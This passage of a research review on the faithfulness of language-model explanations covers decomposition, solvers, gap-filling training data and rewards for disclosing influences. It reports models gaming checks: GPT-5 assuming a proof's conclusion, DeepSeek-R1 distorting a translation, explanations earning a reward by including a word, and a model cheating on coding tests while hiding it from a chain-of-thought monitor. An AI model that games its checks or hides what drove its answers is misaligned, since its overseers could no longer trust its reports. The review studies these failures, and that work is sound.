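| Pruning | 0.786 | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| Pruning and splitting | 0.890 | 0.843 | 0.801 |

Pruning helped Gemma most and barely changed the smaller Qwen model's score. The intervals for all five methods overlap. On NSG, pruning alone made almost no difference to either Qwen model, but combining it with splitting raised the smaller model's score from 0.006 to 0.130 and the larger model's from 0.054 to 0.180.

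With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's explanations seldom mentioned 12 concepts that had a large effect. Pruning reduced that number to 6, and no other method reduced it without pruning. Pruning did not reduce the number for Qwen3.5-9B, which cited different concepts each time it answered the same question. The second model therefore removed different things on each run, which created about as many hidden influences as it eliminated.

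Qwen3.5-27B's original explanations cited 25 concepts much more often than their effects justified. These false citations were twice as common as omissions. Pruning isn't designed to fix them, because it keeps every concept that the explanation cites, including any that had no effect. Adding question splitting reduced the number of falsely cited concepts to 12.

Pruning needs two responses from the main model and three editing tasks from the second, so it takes far less compute than 20 rounds of *FaithLM* and works on any model that accepts a prompt. But the second model has to be good at editing. Luo and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B, which was larger than two of the three models whose explanations it corrected.

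## Breaking the reasoning into explicit steps, in prompts and in training data

A model that reasons before it answers may still leave steps out of its written reasoning. Researchers have tried to control which steps it writes by having it answer a series of smaller questions, having it write a program, or training it on solutions that spell out every step.

### Sub-questions in separate contexts

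*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares chain of thought with two ways of splitting up a question. One example question is whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. A model can split this into two sub-questions, one about when each band formed, and then compare the answers, 1996 and 2004.

In *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model writes and answers the sub-questions in one continuous text. In *factored decomposition*, the model writes the sub-questions first, and software then gives it each sub-question in a fresh prompt without the original question. Later sub-questions can include earlier answers. Finally, the model reads the original question with all the sub-questions and answers, and picks an option.

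Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a model built on the same base model as Claude 1.3 on 1,200 questions about general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. They cut the model's reasoning short and inserted mistakes into it. In a separate test, they had the user suggest a wrong answer.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
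| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

Separate prompts did best on all three faithfulness tests but lowered accuracy by about four points. Writing the sub-questions in one text (middle column) made the answer depend much more on the written steps, but it also made the model easier to sway with a user's suggestion. The protection against such suggestions therefore came from the separate prompts, not from the question-and-answer format. Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged their measures and ranked the single-text format above chain of thought, although it did worse on the test most relevant to omissions.

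The researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion under any method, even with separate prompts. Factored decomposition reduces omissions by keeping the influence away from most of the reasoning, much as Luo and colleagues' pruning does. It can't remove the influence entirely, because the model still reads the full question when it writes the sub-questions and when it combines the answers.

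The hospital story would be harder to split up, because a model can't answer "What dose did the pharmacy label show?" from memory, as it can a question about when a band formed. The software would have to give the model the story without the consultant's line, so someone would have to decide in advance that the line was not evidence. Even on general questions, the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense on their own.

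Causal coverage also depends on the sub-questions. If none of them covers how the wrong dose reached the nurse, the model's answers won't mention the label. Even when systems split the task into two stages, they did little better than guessing on Ghermi and colleagues' film clips.

Choosing the sub-questions has also been difficult in later work. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) used human-checked sub-questions so that bad ones would not distort its comparison of prompts. In a separate check of 120 sets of sub-questions written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, most were usable, but sets written by weaker models were less reliable.

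### Letting a program work out the answer

In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) went further by having the model only translate the question into a chain of formal steps, such as a computer program. A *solver* then works out the answer. The solver is ordinary software that always gives the same result for the same input, and it can't use a hint that isn't in the program.

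A program for the hospital story might contain one fact and five rules:

```
entered(tenfold)
entered(D)      →  label(D)
label(D)        →  given(D)
given(tenfold)  →  low_pressure
low_pressure    →  faint
faint           →  broken_hip
```

If the model leaves out the rule that leads from the label to the nurse, the solver can't derive the broken hip. A human reader would fill that gap without noticing, so the solver is the stricter check. But the model could also write the single rule "entered(tenfold) → broken_hip", and the solver would still derive the broken hip, because it checks only that the steps connect, not that they are small enough to be useful.

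Lyu and colleagues write that their design guarantees a faithful explanation of the answer. This is true of the second stage, because the answer follows from the program, but the guarantee doesn't cover why the model wrote that program. A model swayed by the consultant could leave the wet floor out of the program, and the solver then wouldn't use it. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar design for logic problems, describes its reasoning as faithful as long as the model has formulated the problem correctly.

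#### When the translation hides the gap

Newer research has therefore focused on the translation. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tests whether models will distort the translation to make a proof work. It asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate and prove 303 logic problems in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof.

When one model did the whole task in a single pass, the researchers found no systematic cheating. Even when told to prove a particular answer, the models usually reported failure if that answer didn't follow. But when the researchers split the task in two and told the model not to change its translation while writing the proof, GPT-5 added assumptions in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed, it assumed the conclusion.

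In one problem, the premise is that somebody won at a certain place, and the question is whether that person won at an event held there. The proof needs a linking rule that the text never states. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an assumption, but then reported the answer as uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the event, so the proof did not need the missing rule. It had written in its reasoning that this reading would make the proof trivial.

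GPT-5's change is easy to find by comparing the two stages, but DeepSeek-R1's is much harder to find because its translation and proof agree with each other. A reader who checked only the proof would find no missing step.

Contracts have such gaps throughout. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, relabelled 400 examples from real confidentiality agreements according to strict logic. In 71 of them, a conclusion that earlier annotators had accepted did not strictly follow from the text. One agreement covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would conclude that this includes spoken information, but a solver can't unless someone adds the rule that speech is a form of disclosure.

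The researchers then had five models translate contract clauses into logic. All five were more accurate when they judged the formal version themselves than when a solver did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 83.0% on its own and 74.5% with the solver. But all the models sometimes reported conclusions that contradicted the solver, without having carried out the formal reasoning. In those cases the formal steps only appear to derive the answer, so letting the models judge gives less trustworthy explanations than using the solver, even though it is more accurate.

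#### Checking the translation

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, check a translation from ordinary language into logic by translating it back, translating the result into logic again, and testing whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Among rules from Texas traffic and wildlife laws, those that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed.

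The test is better at detecting unstable translations than omissions. If the first translation of the hospital story leaves out the label, the text made from it will too, and so will the second translation, so the two formal versions will match.

Comparing the formal version with the original text avoids this problem. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) used two judge models from different developers to make this comparison for mathematical statements. Its criterion agreed with most human reviewers in 91.5% of cases. For one system, the share of statements that Lean accepted was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share that also passed the judges, and people confirmed 23.8 of those points as real translation errors. The judges were less useful for two models that made few mistakes, where only 4 of the 54 statements they rejected contained a translation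 error.

### Filling the gaps in training data

Solver-checked steps can also be used as training data, as *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) proposes. Developers already have large collections of written solutions, but many of these leave out steps that seemed obvious to the writer. *Mind the Gap* (2025) calls such an omission a "thought leap" and trains a model, CoT-Bridge, to add the missing steps.

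One of its examples is to find how many times someone must throw two eight-sided dice to be sure of repeating a total. A short solution gives the smallest total as 2 and the largest as 16, then adds 15 and 1 to get 16 throws. It leaves out that 15 is the number of possible totals from 2 to 16.

#### How much the gaps hurt

To measure how much missing steps in training data hurt a model's performance, the researchers removed random steps from maths solutions, always keeping the last one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on each version and tested it on school maths problems at regular intervals.

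| Steps removed from each solution | Accuracy at the end of training | Best accuracy at any test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 70.5% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 66.6% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 3 | 39.8% | 48.4% |
| All but the last | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The paper's headline result is that removing three steps lowered accuracy at the end of training by 27.83 percentage points, compared with removing none. Accuracy varied considerably between tests, and comparing the best results instead gives a drop of about 22 points, which is still large.

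Hwang and colleagues cut the middle out of long reasoning traces without losing accuracy, probably because a long trace has far more steps to spare than a short school maths solution.

#### Training a model to restore steps

The researchers trained CoT-Bridge using a collection of unusually complete maths solutions. They took solutions with at least six steps and removed up to three, depending on length, but left about a fifth of the solutions whole so that the model would also learn to recognise when nothing was missing. In each of the resulting 588,000 training examples, CoT-Bridge had to identify where steps were missing, if any, and write them.

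CoT-Bridge found about 78% of the gaps in held-out solutions, and about 78% of the places it marked were real gaps. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model without this training, scored about 34% on both measures. The researchers evaluated the restored text with BERTScore, which can give a high score to a step that lacks the decisive fact, so the evidence that CoT-Bridge finds gaps is stronger than the evidence that it fills them correctly.

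They then ran CoT-Bridge on two existing datasets, MetaMathQA and NuminaMath, and trained small models on the original and repaired versions. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of maths problems. The last column shows the results when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct added the missing steps instead of CoT-Bridge.

| Trained model and dataset | Original data | Repaired by CoT-Bridge | Repaired by Qwen2.5-72B |
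|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | 33.1% | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NuminaMath | 43.9% | 49.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 42.6% | 45.9% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 52.9% | 56.3% | 54.4% |

Repairing the data helped in every case, by up to 5.87 points. The small Qwen model still scored higher after reinforcement learning if it had started from repaired data (64.0% versus 60.9%).

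Closing gaps may not account for all of this improvement. The largest average gain, 5.9 points, falls to 3.9 without one test of only 40 competition problems, where accuracy rose by 15.6 points. Extra explanation also seems to help where no gap has been identified. For the small Qwen model on MetaMathQA, adding steps at random places produced a gain of 1.8 points, compared with 3.4 from filling identified gaps.

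In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers removed some of the added steps from the repaired NuminaMath data and trained the small Qwen model again. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points without the steps added in the middle of solutions, which were 56% of the added steps, and by 3.0 points without those added at the end, which were only 2%. It would be odd for 2% of the steps to matter almost as much as 56%, so differences of about three points may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

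All these gains are in accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 rated the repaired solutions higher than the originals, but the repaired solutions were training data. The researchers did not report whether the trained models skipped fewer steps in their own solutions.

CoT-Bridge would also face a harder task with stories. In maths, a missing step usually follows from the steps around it, but the link between the clerk's error and the nurse's action is a fact about what happened that day. A model with the full story can find the label there, but a model with only the gapped explanation might fill the gap with an invented event, such as a doctor signing the order.

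### Causal questions with opposite answers

CoT-Bridge's training data was about maths. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) trained a model on cause-and-effect questions designed so that matching familiar wording would lead to the wrong answer.

The two questions in each pair involve the same three events but have opposite answers. For example, the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams, so the answer to "Will the increase of umbrella sales cause traffic jams during monsoon season?" is no, and the answer to "Will monsoon season cause the increase of umbrella sales and traffic jams?" is yes. One question goes into the training data and the other into the test, so a model that repeats the answer it saw in training for the same events will get the test question wrong.

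A second set covers causal chains, in which one event causes a second, which causes a third. In each pair, one question is whether the first event causes the third directly, and the other is whether it does so through the second. These pairs come close to testing whether the model can detect an intermediate step. The third set covers *colliders*, where two separate causes have the same effect.

The researchers compared three ways of fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The first used only the answers. The second, explicit chain-of-thought training, added a short statement of the causal structure before each answer. The third, which they call implicit causal reasoning, started in the same way but gradually removed the reasoning from the loss, beginning with its earliest tokens:

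$$L = -\left(\sum_{k} m_k\,\log p(s_k \mid x,\ s_{<k}) + \log p(y \mid x,\ s)\right)$$

Here *x* is the question, *s* is the reasoning, *y* is the answer, and *m* with the subscript *k* is 1 if reasoning token *k* still counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't. The idea is that the model will learn to do the reasoning internally. These are the shares of 1,000 test questions answered correctly in each set:

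| Training | Common cause | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Explicit reasoning | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Implicit reasoning | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Training on answers barely helped, while training with reasoning steps helped a great deal. This is good evidence that written steps can teach a model something that answers alone do not. The gains were smallest on causal chains. The two kinds of reasoning training gave similar results except on chains, where the implicit version did clearly better.

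The researchers also added the same irrelevant text before the reasoning in every training example. Accuracy then fell by an average of 16 percentage points with explicit training and 9 points with implicit training. They take the smaller fall as a sign that the implicit method relies less on surface wording. A simpler explanation is that the implicit method removes the earliest tokens from the loss first. These include the irrelevant text, so the model soon stops learning to reproduce it. This could make the model more robust without improving its causal reasoning.

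It is also unclear how much of the reasoning became internal. The masked tokens no longer count towards the loss, but they stay in the model's input during training, and the model can still write out reasoning before it answers at test time. CausalFlip scores only the final yes or no, so a model could get the chain questions right without mentioning the event in the middle. On those questions, the method that put less weight on written steps had the best results.

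### Changing the data or changing the objective

These training methods differ in what they add to the example texts, but the model still learns the written steps by predicting the next token. If *q* is the distribution of ordinary reference explanations and *q′* is the distribution of decomposed ones, then decomposition makes this change to the expected loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] \quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q'}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right]$$

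The expression in the brackets stays the same. It still gives a token no extra weight for carrying a necessary event. Implicit causal reasoning does alter the loss, but only by ignoring some tokens. Changing the objective means replacing the expression itself, for example with a reward *R* for texts that the model writes:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[R(x, y)\right]$$

The reward could depend on whether the text states the necessary events or mentions what changed the answer. The next-token loss can't depend on either, because it only compares the model's predictions with a fixed text.

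#### A decomposed example for the hospital story

Better data can still prevent some omissions. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to explain accidents and writes the hospital example as numbered steps:

1. The clerk entered ten times the correct dose. (Stated in the story)
2. The pharmacy label showed that dose. (Because of step 1)
3. The nurse gave the dose on the label. (Because of step 2)
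4. The patient's blood pressure fell. (Because of step 3)
5. The patient fainted on standing up. (Because of step 4)
6. The patient fell and broke a hip. (Because of step 5)

The answer, "C, the clerical error", follows the last step. The notes in brackets borrow an idea from fine-grained attribution distillation, a training method presented at COLING 2025 in which each step cites the steps it uses. *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses a similar structure for fact-checking, where a model builds a graph of how its claims and evidence depend on each other.

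The numbered format helps when a model would otherwise skip the label because its references mention it in several different ways. If every reference gives the label as step 2 and starts that step with the same words, those words become the most probable ones at that point.

The citations make some gaps easy to detect. If the model drops step 2 but step 3 still cites it, a simple program can flag the broken reference. But the model may instead write "The nurse gave ten times the correct dose (because of step 1)". This leaves out the label without creating a broken reference, so someone would have to check whether step 1 is enough to explain step 3.

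| Possible omission | Does the decomposed example prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The model skips the label because the references word it in several ways | Usually, if every reference uses the same steps and similar wording |
| The model skips a necessary event in a new kind of accident | Not reliably, because no reference shows which events that story needs |
| The model fills step 2 with "The pharmacy prepared the drug" | No, because the step has the right form but lacks the necessary fact |
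| The explanation leaves out a failure that the developer did not list, such as the computer accepting the dose | No, because the training data leaves it out too |
| The explanation leaves out the consultant's opinion | No |

The second and third rows are the main risks for causal coverage. Ghermi and colleagues' reference chains were already lists of events, but fine-tuning on them raised Causal-QA only slightly. A list format alone is therefore unlikely to be enough.

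The last row shows a problem that more detailed references cannot fix. If the developer added the step "The consultant recommended C," a model that picked C because of the consultant would learn to disclose a real influence, but a model that would have picked C anyway would learn to cite an influence that made no difference. The correct example therefore depends on the model, and may become wrong when further training changes how that model answers.

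## Training objectives that reward disclosure

The right explanation depends on the model, so the training signal has to come from the model too. A developer can get that signal by asking the model the hospital question with and without the consultant's line and comparing the answers.

Two early methods trained for properties other than disclosure. MARIO (2023), by Sahana Ramnath and colleagues, rewarded explanations from which an outside judge could work out the correct answer. Cheah and colleagues object that this favours persuasive explanations and may teach a model to hide its biases. FRODO (2024), by Debjit Paul and colleagues, trained one module to prefer valid reasoning to deliberately flawed reasoning, and another to base its answer on the reasoning it received. This makes the answer depend on the stated reasoning, but that reasoning can still omit something that influenced the model.

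### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

Cheah and colleagues built a reward from the kind of insertion that Phi-CCT uses. They added either a random word or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is C, which always pointed to a wrong option. They compared the model's answers with and without the insertion, then scored its explanation of the answer it gave with the insertion present:

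$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *I* is 1 if the insertion changed the answer, and *M* is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. The insertion changed the answer in half of the training examples, so a model that always or never mentioned it would earn the reward only half the time. The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training made the rewarded ones more likely. Training took about 60 hours per model on one consumer graphics card.

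The researchers also tested whether supervised fine-tuning could teach a model to reply yes or no when asked if an insertion had changed its answer. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation between its replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words, and from about zero to 0.59 for opinions. But when asked to explain an answer, the fine-tuned models still failed to disclose the insertion, and often wrote that the word had not affected their decision.

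Reinforcement learning did teach disclosure. These are the Phi-CCT scores, where 0 means that mentions are unrelated to influence. The familiar question sets are the two that the models trained on, and the new ones are two others:

| Model and insertion | Familiar sets, before | Familiar sets, after | New sets, before | New sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
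| Qwen3-8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, opinions | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The improvement on familiar question sets is large in every row. Only Qwen3-8B with opinions kept its full improvement on new sets, although Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer as consistent. With random words, both models were close to zero on the new sets.

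Learning to disclose one kind of insertion hardly helped with the other. The best result was 0.178, for Llama, but the paper is inconsistent about which combination of training and test produced it. According to the text, Llama was trained on random words and tested on opinions. In the results table, that combination scored 0.057 and the reverse scored 0.178. Cheah and colleagues suggest that training on random words, which follow no template, led Llama to learn a general rule linking influence to disclosure. If the table is right, there is little evidence for that.

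#### What the reward leaves out

An explanation can earn the full reward without acknowledging what changed the model's answer. In one example, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and gets straight to the point, and the model has to choose what Remy will want to do next. When the researchers added the word "tutorially" to one of the options, Llama's answer changed from giving organised directions to making sure they were accurate. After training, Llama explained that Remy would be concise and would not worry about whether the directions were accurate or organised "in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts Llama's answer and doesn't acknowledge that the word changed it, but it earned the full reward because it contained the word.

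Training also shortened the explanations, especially those that left out the insertion. Cheah and colleagues think the models became cautious, since a shorter explanation is less likely to mention something that had no influence. They found no increase in copying from the prompt, another way to game the reward. But shorter explanations may have lower causal coverage. If the consultant changed the answer, "C, because the consultant recommends it" gets the same reward as an explanation that also lists all six events.

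The influence labels can also go out of date, because the researchers computed them only once, from the model before training. If the consultant's line later stops changing the model's answer, training will still reward the model for mentioning it. Cheah and colleagues warn that some of the improvement may come from the models' answers drifting towards the old labels. Recomputing the labels at every step would avoid this but require many more runs. The researchers also didn't measure whether training made the models' answers less accurate.

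### Supervised training with the model's own labels

Models can also learn disclosure without reinforcement learning. Cheah and colleagues fine-tuned their models on yes-or-no replies. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) fine-tuned models on explanations instead and got better results.

The researchers blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of the model's original answer. The word with the largest effect became the reference explanation. For the text "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, that word might be "hate". They trained two Tulu-2 models on 50,000 such examples. They then had the models name the most important word in new texts and blanked out that word to see whether the answer changed.

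On social media posts, the larger model's answer changed in 14.0% of cases before training and 25.5% after. This improvement is bigger than it seems because often no single word can change the answer. Even the reference explanations passed this test only about 30% of the time.

The training also generalised to some extent. A model trained to name the important word got better at rewriting a sentence to reverse its own answer, although it had never been trained to do this. Transfer to new tasks was weaker. After training on social media posts, the share of explanations that passed rose by 7.2 percentage points on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and by 4.4 points on news topics. Models trained to blank out or replace the word, instead of naming it, transferred poorly to new tasks.

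These results show that fixed examples can teach a simple kind of disclosure if they come from the model's own behaviour. Extending the method to chains of thought would be hard because, as Doi and colleagues point out, each step in a reference chain would have to influence the later steps as well as the answer.

#### Learning from pairs of explanations

Full-sentence explanations are harder to teach by imitation. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B answer common-sense questions and write five explanations of each answer. They computed an attribution map for each answer and each explanation, then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similarly the explanation's map and the answer's map ranked the words of the prompt.

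They then compared two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning used only the highest-scoring explanation for each question. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring explanations, and made the better one more likely relative to the worse one. DPO raised the average correlation by 13%, from 0.182 to 0.206, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 41%, to 0.107.

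Admoni and colleagues conclude that training has to show the model what makes one explanation better than another. That may be right, but it doesn't fully explain why fine-tuning the model to imitate its own best explanations made the score so much worse. Fine-tuning may have changed something else, such as the explanations' style.

DPO also barely raised the average score of the worst explanation for each question, from 0.1083 to 0.1087 on Qwen2.5-7B. Gains under one attribution method largely failed to appear under another. Two of these methods, compared on the same sets of five explanations, gave the same explanation the highest score about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. A model trained on one method's scores may therefore be learning that method's definition of influence.

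A high score doesn't guarantee disclosure either, because an explanation's attribution map shows which words of the prompt affected its wording, not which influences it reports. In the broken hip example, the consultant's line could determine the explanation's whole argument. The explanation's map could then match the answer's map quite well, even if the explanation never mentioned the consultant.

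### Models that describe their own computations

The labels can also come from inside the model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to answer three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a particular internal feature?
- How would the output change if someone replaced part of the model's internal activity?
- Would the answer change if someone removed part of the prompt, such as a hint?

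The correct answers for training came from existing interpretability methods. When describing features of Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with the reference descriptions. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1 at best. Reusing the description of the most similar known feature scored only 58.5. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. However, closely related models did just as well, with Llama-3-8B scoring 77.0, so similar internals seem to be enough for this level of accuracy.

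These copies changed during training, but the model they described stayed fixed. A trained copy therefore describes the model it started from, much as the stale labels do in the experiments with inserted words. The question about removing a hint is also a test of detection, since someone has to ask about the hint. The yes-or-no experiment suggests that a model could answer this question well and still leave the hint out of its ordinary explanations.

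### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

An explanation that omits an influence will mislead anyone who uses it to predict the model's next answer. Hase and Potts (2026) turned this into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They add a cue, such as a professor's opinion, to a question with two options and have the model reason and answer. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right, so reasoning that omitted the professor's influence would fail.

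The model then rewrites a failed chain to state that the cue influenced it, with up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. Training makes the successful version more likely and the failed one less likely. Hase and Potts found this five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone, which relies on the model writing a good chain by itself. Like the one-word explanations, the rewritten chains work as examples because they depend on what the model did.

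They measured the result with the G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator recognises from the reasoning. If a model disclosed 25% of the cues that changed its answers and wrongly cited a cue for 4% of the answers that no cue had changed, the G-mean would be about 49%. If it cited a cue for every answer, the G-mean would be 0.

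Training improved the G-mean by about 35 points in experiments with models of up to 235 billion parameters. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but they improved more. In a direct comparison, the gain was 27 points with this method and 5 points with verbalization fine-tuning, an earlier method that also trains on chains rewritten to disclose the use of the cue.

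The results outside this setting were much weaker. When the changed question was a related one, for example with "most" replaced by "least", training made the simulator's predictions only 2 points more accurate. The improvement did not extend to cues that argue against an option instead of for it. The models seem to have learned to disclose that they followed a suggestion, but not to report influences in general. The training also does not discourage a model from following suggestions such as the professor's, as long as its reasoning shows that it did.

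In *Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness*, Malladi and Srivastava also reward predictions, but they train a separate model, OPeX, to explain another model's behaviour. They reward OPeX for explanations that recover the answers the other model has already given and that predict its answers to new inputs. OPeX, which has 8 billion parameters, scored about 0.99 on the first measure and 0.85 on the second, ahead of GPT-4o and human-written explanations. In a user study, people's classification accuracy was 15% better with its explanations than with strong alternatives. This is good evidence that a reward can produce useful descriptions of a model's behaviour, but not that a model can learn to report its own reasons.

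### When the judge sees only the text

Ordinary preference training can make disclosure worse. It often uses a reward model, which has access to the prompt and the response but not to how the main model reached its answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studied what happens when the prompt contains a cue that the main model has been told not to use.

In one task, Llama-3.1-8B solved maths problems with a "math book" in the prompt that included the solution. The reward model gave higher scores to correct answers but lower scores to responses that disclosed using the book. Using it to pick the best of 16 responses, rather than taking a single response, raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% but lowered the share of responses that disclosed using the book from 2.7% to 1.7%. The other task was to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone's job without relying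 on stereotypes.

Ferreira and colleagues gave the reward model the information it lacked. They removed the cue from the prompt and asked the question again. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response that admitted to using the cue, and the reward model scored this longer version. A stricter variant added the sentence only if the original answer was also the one that the cue favoured. They then trained Llama with DPO on the reward model's preferences. The table shows how often the explanation hid a cue that the answer seemed to depend on:

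| Training | Pronoun task | Maths task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 27.2% |
| Ordinary reward model | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| Admission added if the answer changed | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| Admission added by the stricter rule | 11.7% | 32.5% |

Training with the ordinary reward model made hidden cues more common in both tasks. Adding the admission brought them below their original rate in the pronoun task but made little difference in maths. The harm also depends on which reward model is used. With a smaller one, ordinary training reduced hidden cues in the pronoun task from 14.1% to 9.8%.

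The method makes hiding the cue pointless, but it doesn't exactly reward disclosure. A response gets the extra sentence even if it has already admitted to using the cue, so an honest explanation has no clear advantage over a dishonest one. The surest way for a model to score well is therefore to stop using the cue. That is a good result when the cue is a gender stereotype, but not when it is a symptom that a doctor would want to know about.

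### Rewards for the steps themselves

The methods so far mostly target influences from the prompt. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li et al., 2026) rewards individual reasoning steps. The models answer questions that require several documents, and a verifier checks each written step against the evidence needed for the answer. If a response scores above average, supported steps get full credit and unsupported steps get less. If it scores below average, unsupported steps receive most of the penalty.

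Compared with earlier reinforcement learning methods, this lowered the rate of made-up answers by 4.7 percentage points and raised the rate of correct answers by 1.6 points. The proportion of supported steps rose by 31.1% on question types used in training and by 6.5% on others.

The stated goal would rule out missing steps, but the check doesn't:

$$\text{goal: } \phi(\tau) = \mathcal{E}(q) \qquad\qquad \text{check on each step: } \phi(s_j) \subseteq \mathcal{E}(q)$$

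Here *φ* is the evidence used by the whole response *τ* or by a single step *s*ⱼ, and *E(q)* is the smallest set of evidence needed to answer the question. The goal is for a response to use all of the evidence in that set and nothing else, but the check only tests that no step uses evidence outside it.

If an explanation of the broken hip skips the pharmacy label, every remaining step is still supported and passes the check. The omission lowers the model's reward only if it leads to a wrong answer. If the explanation instead falsely claims that the nurse misread the label, that step fails. A step that disclosed the consultant's influence would probably fail too, because the consultant's opinion is not evidence about the accident. "Faithful" here means supported by the evidence, and rewarding that can discourage a model from revealing what drove its answer.

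#### Information shared by the chain and the output

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a reward that needs no list of evidence or influences. It is based on the mutual information between the chain of thought and the output, which measures how much the chain helps to predict the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. The model writes *n* chains and outputs for the same prompt, and each chain earns:

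$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{p(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{p}(o_i \mid x)}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *z*ᵢ is a chain, *o*ᵢ is the output that followed it, and |*o*ᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. *p̄* is the average probability of that output across all *n* chains. The reward is high if the output is much more probable after its own chain than it is on average across the chains.

Suppose the model writes four chains for the hospital question, each followed by a one-token answer. It blames the clerk in one chain, after which C has a probability of 0.9, and the wet floor in the other three, after which C has a probability of 0.1. The average is 0.3, so the reward for the chain that blames the clerk is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the consultant's line instead makes C 90% likely after any chain, the average is 0.9 and the reward is 0, whether or not the chain mentions the consultant. Like Liu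 and colleagues' measure, the formula takes the prompt as given, including the consultant's line.

The training has two safeguards. It caps the reward for chains that are already informative, so that most of the incentive to improve applies to the others. It also penalises the model for changing what it outputs after a given chain, which discourages it from writing chains in a code that readers can't understand.

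In the experiment closest to causal coverage, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter chains. GPT-5.6-Luna gave each chain a single rating from 0 to 4, based on how easy it was to understand and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. On hard science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after this training. Training with the new reward then recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

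This is encouraging, but Anwar and colleagues found that simply rewarding longer chains was competitive in this experiment. The measurement also relies on a language model to judge completeness, and in earlier tests such judges often overlooked deleted steps.

For programming tasks, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on tests and to write chains of thought that hid the cheating. A monitor reading the chains caught 1.4% of the cheating before the new training and 37.4% after it. Length can't explain this increase. Rewarding length alone produced chains of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating.

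Much of the benefit came from the model cheating less, rather than from it disclosing that it had cheated. It cheated on 86% of the tasks before training and 27% after. Anwar and colleagues call this *replacement*, as opposed to *revelation*, where a model does the same thing but discloses it. Their reward doesn't favour either.

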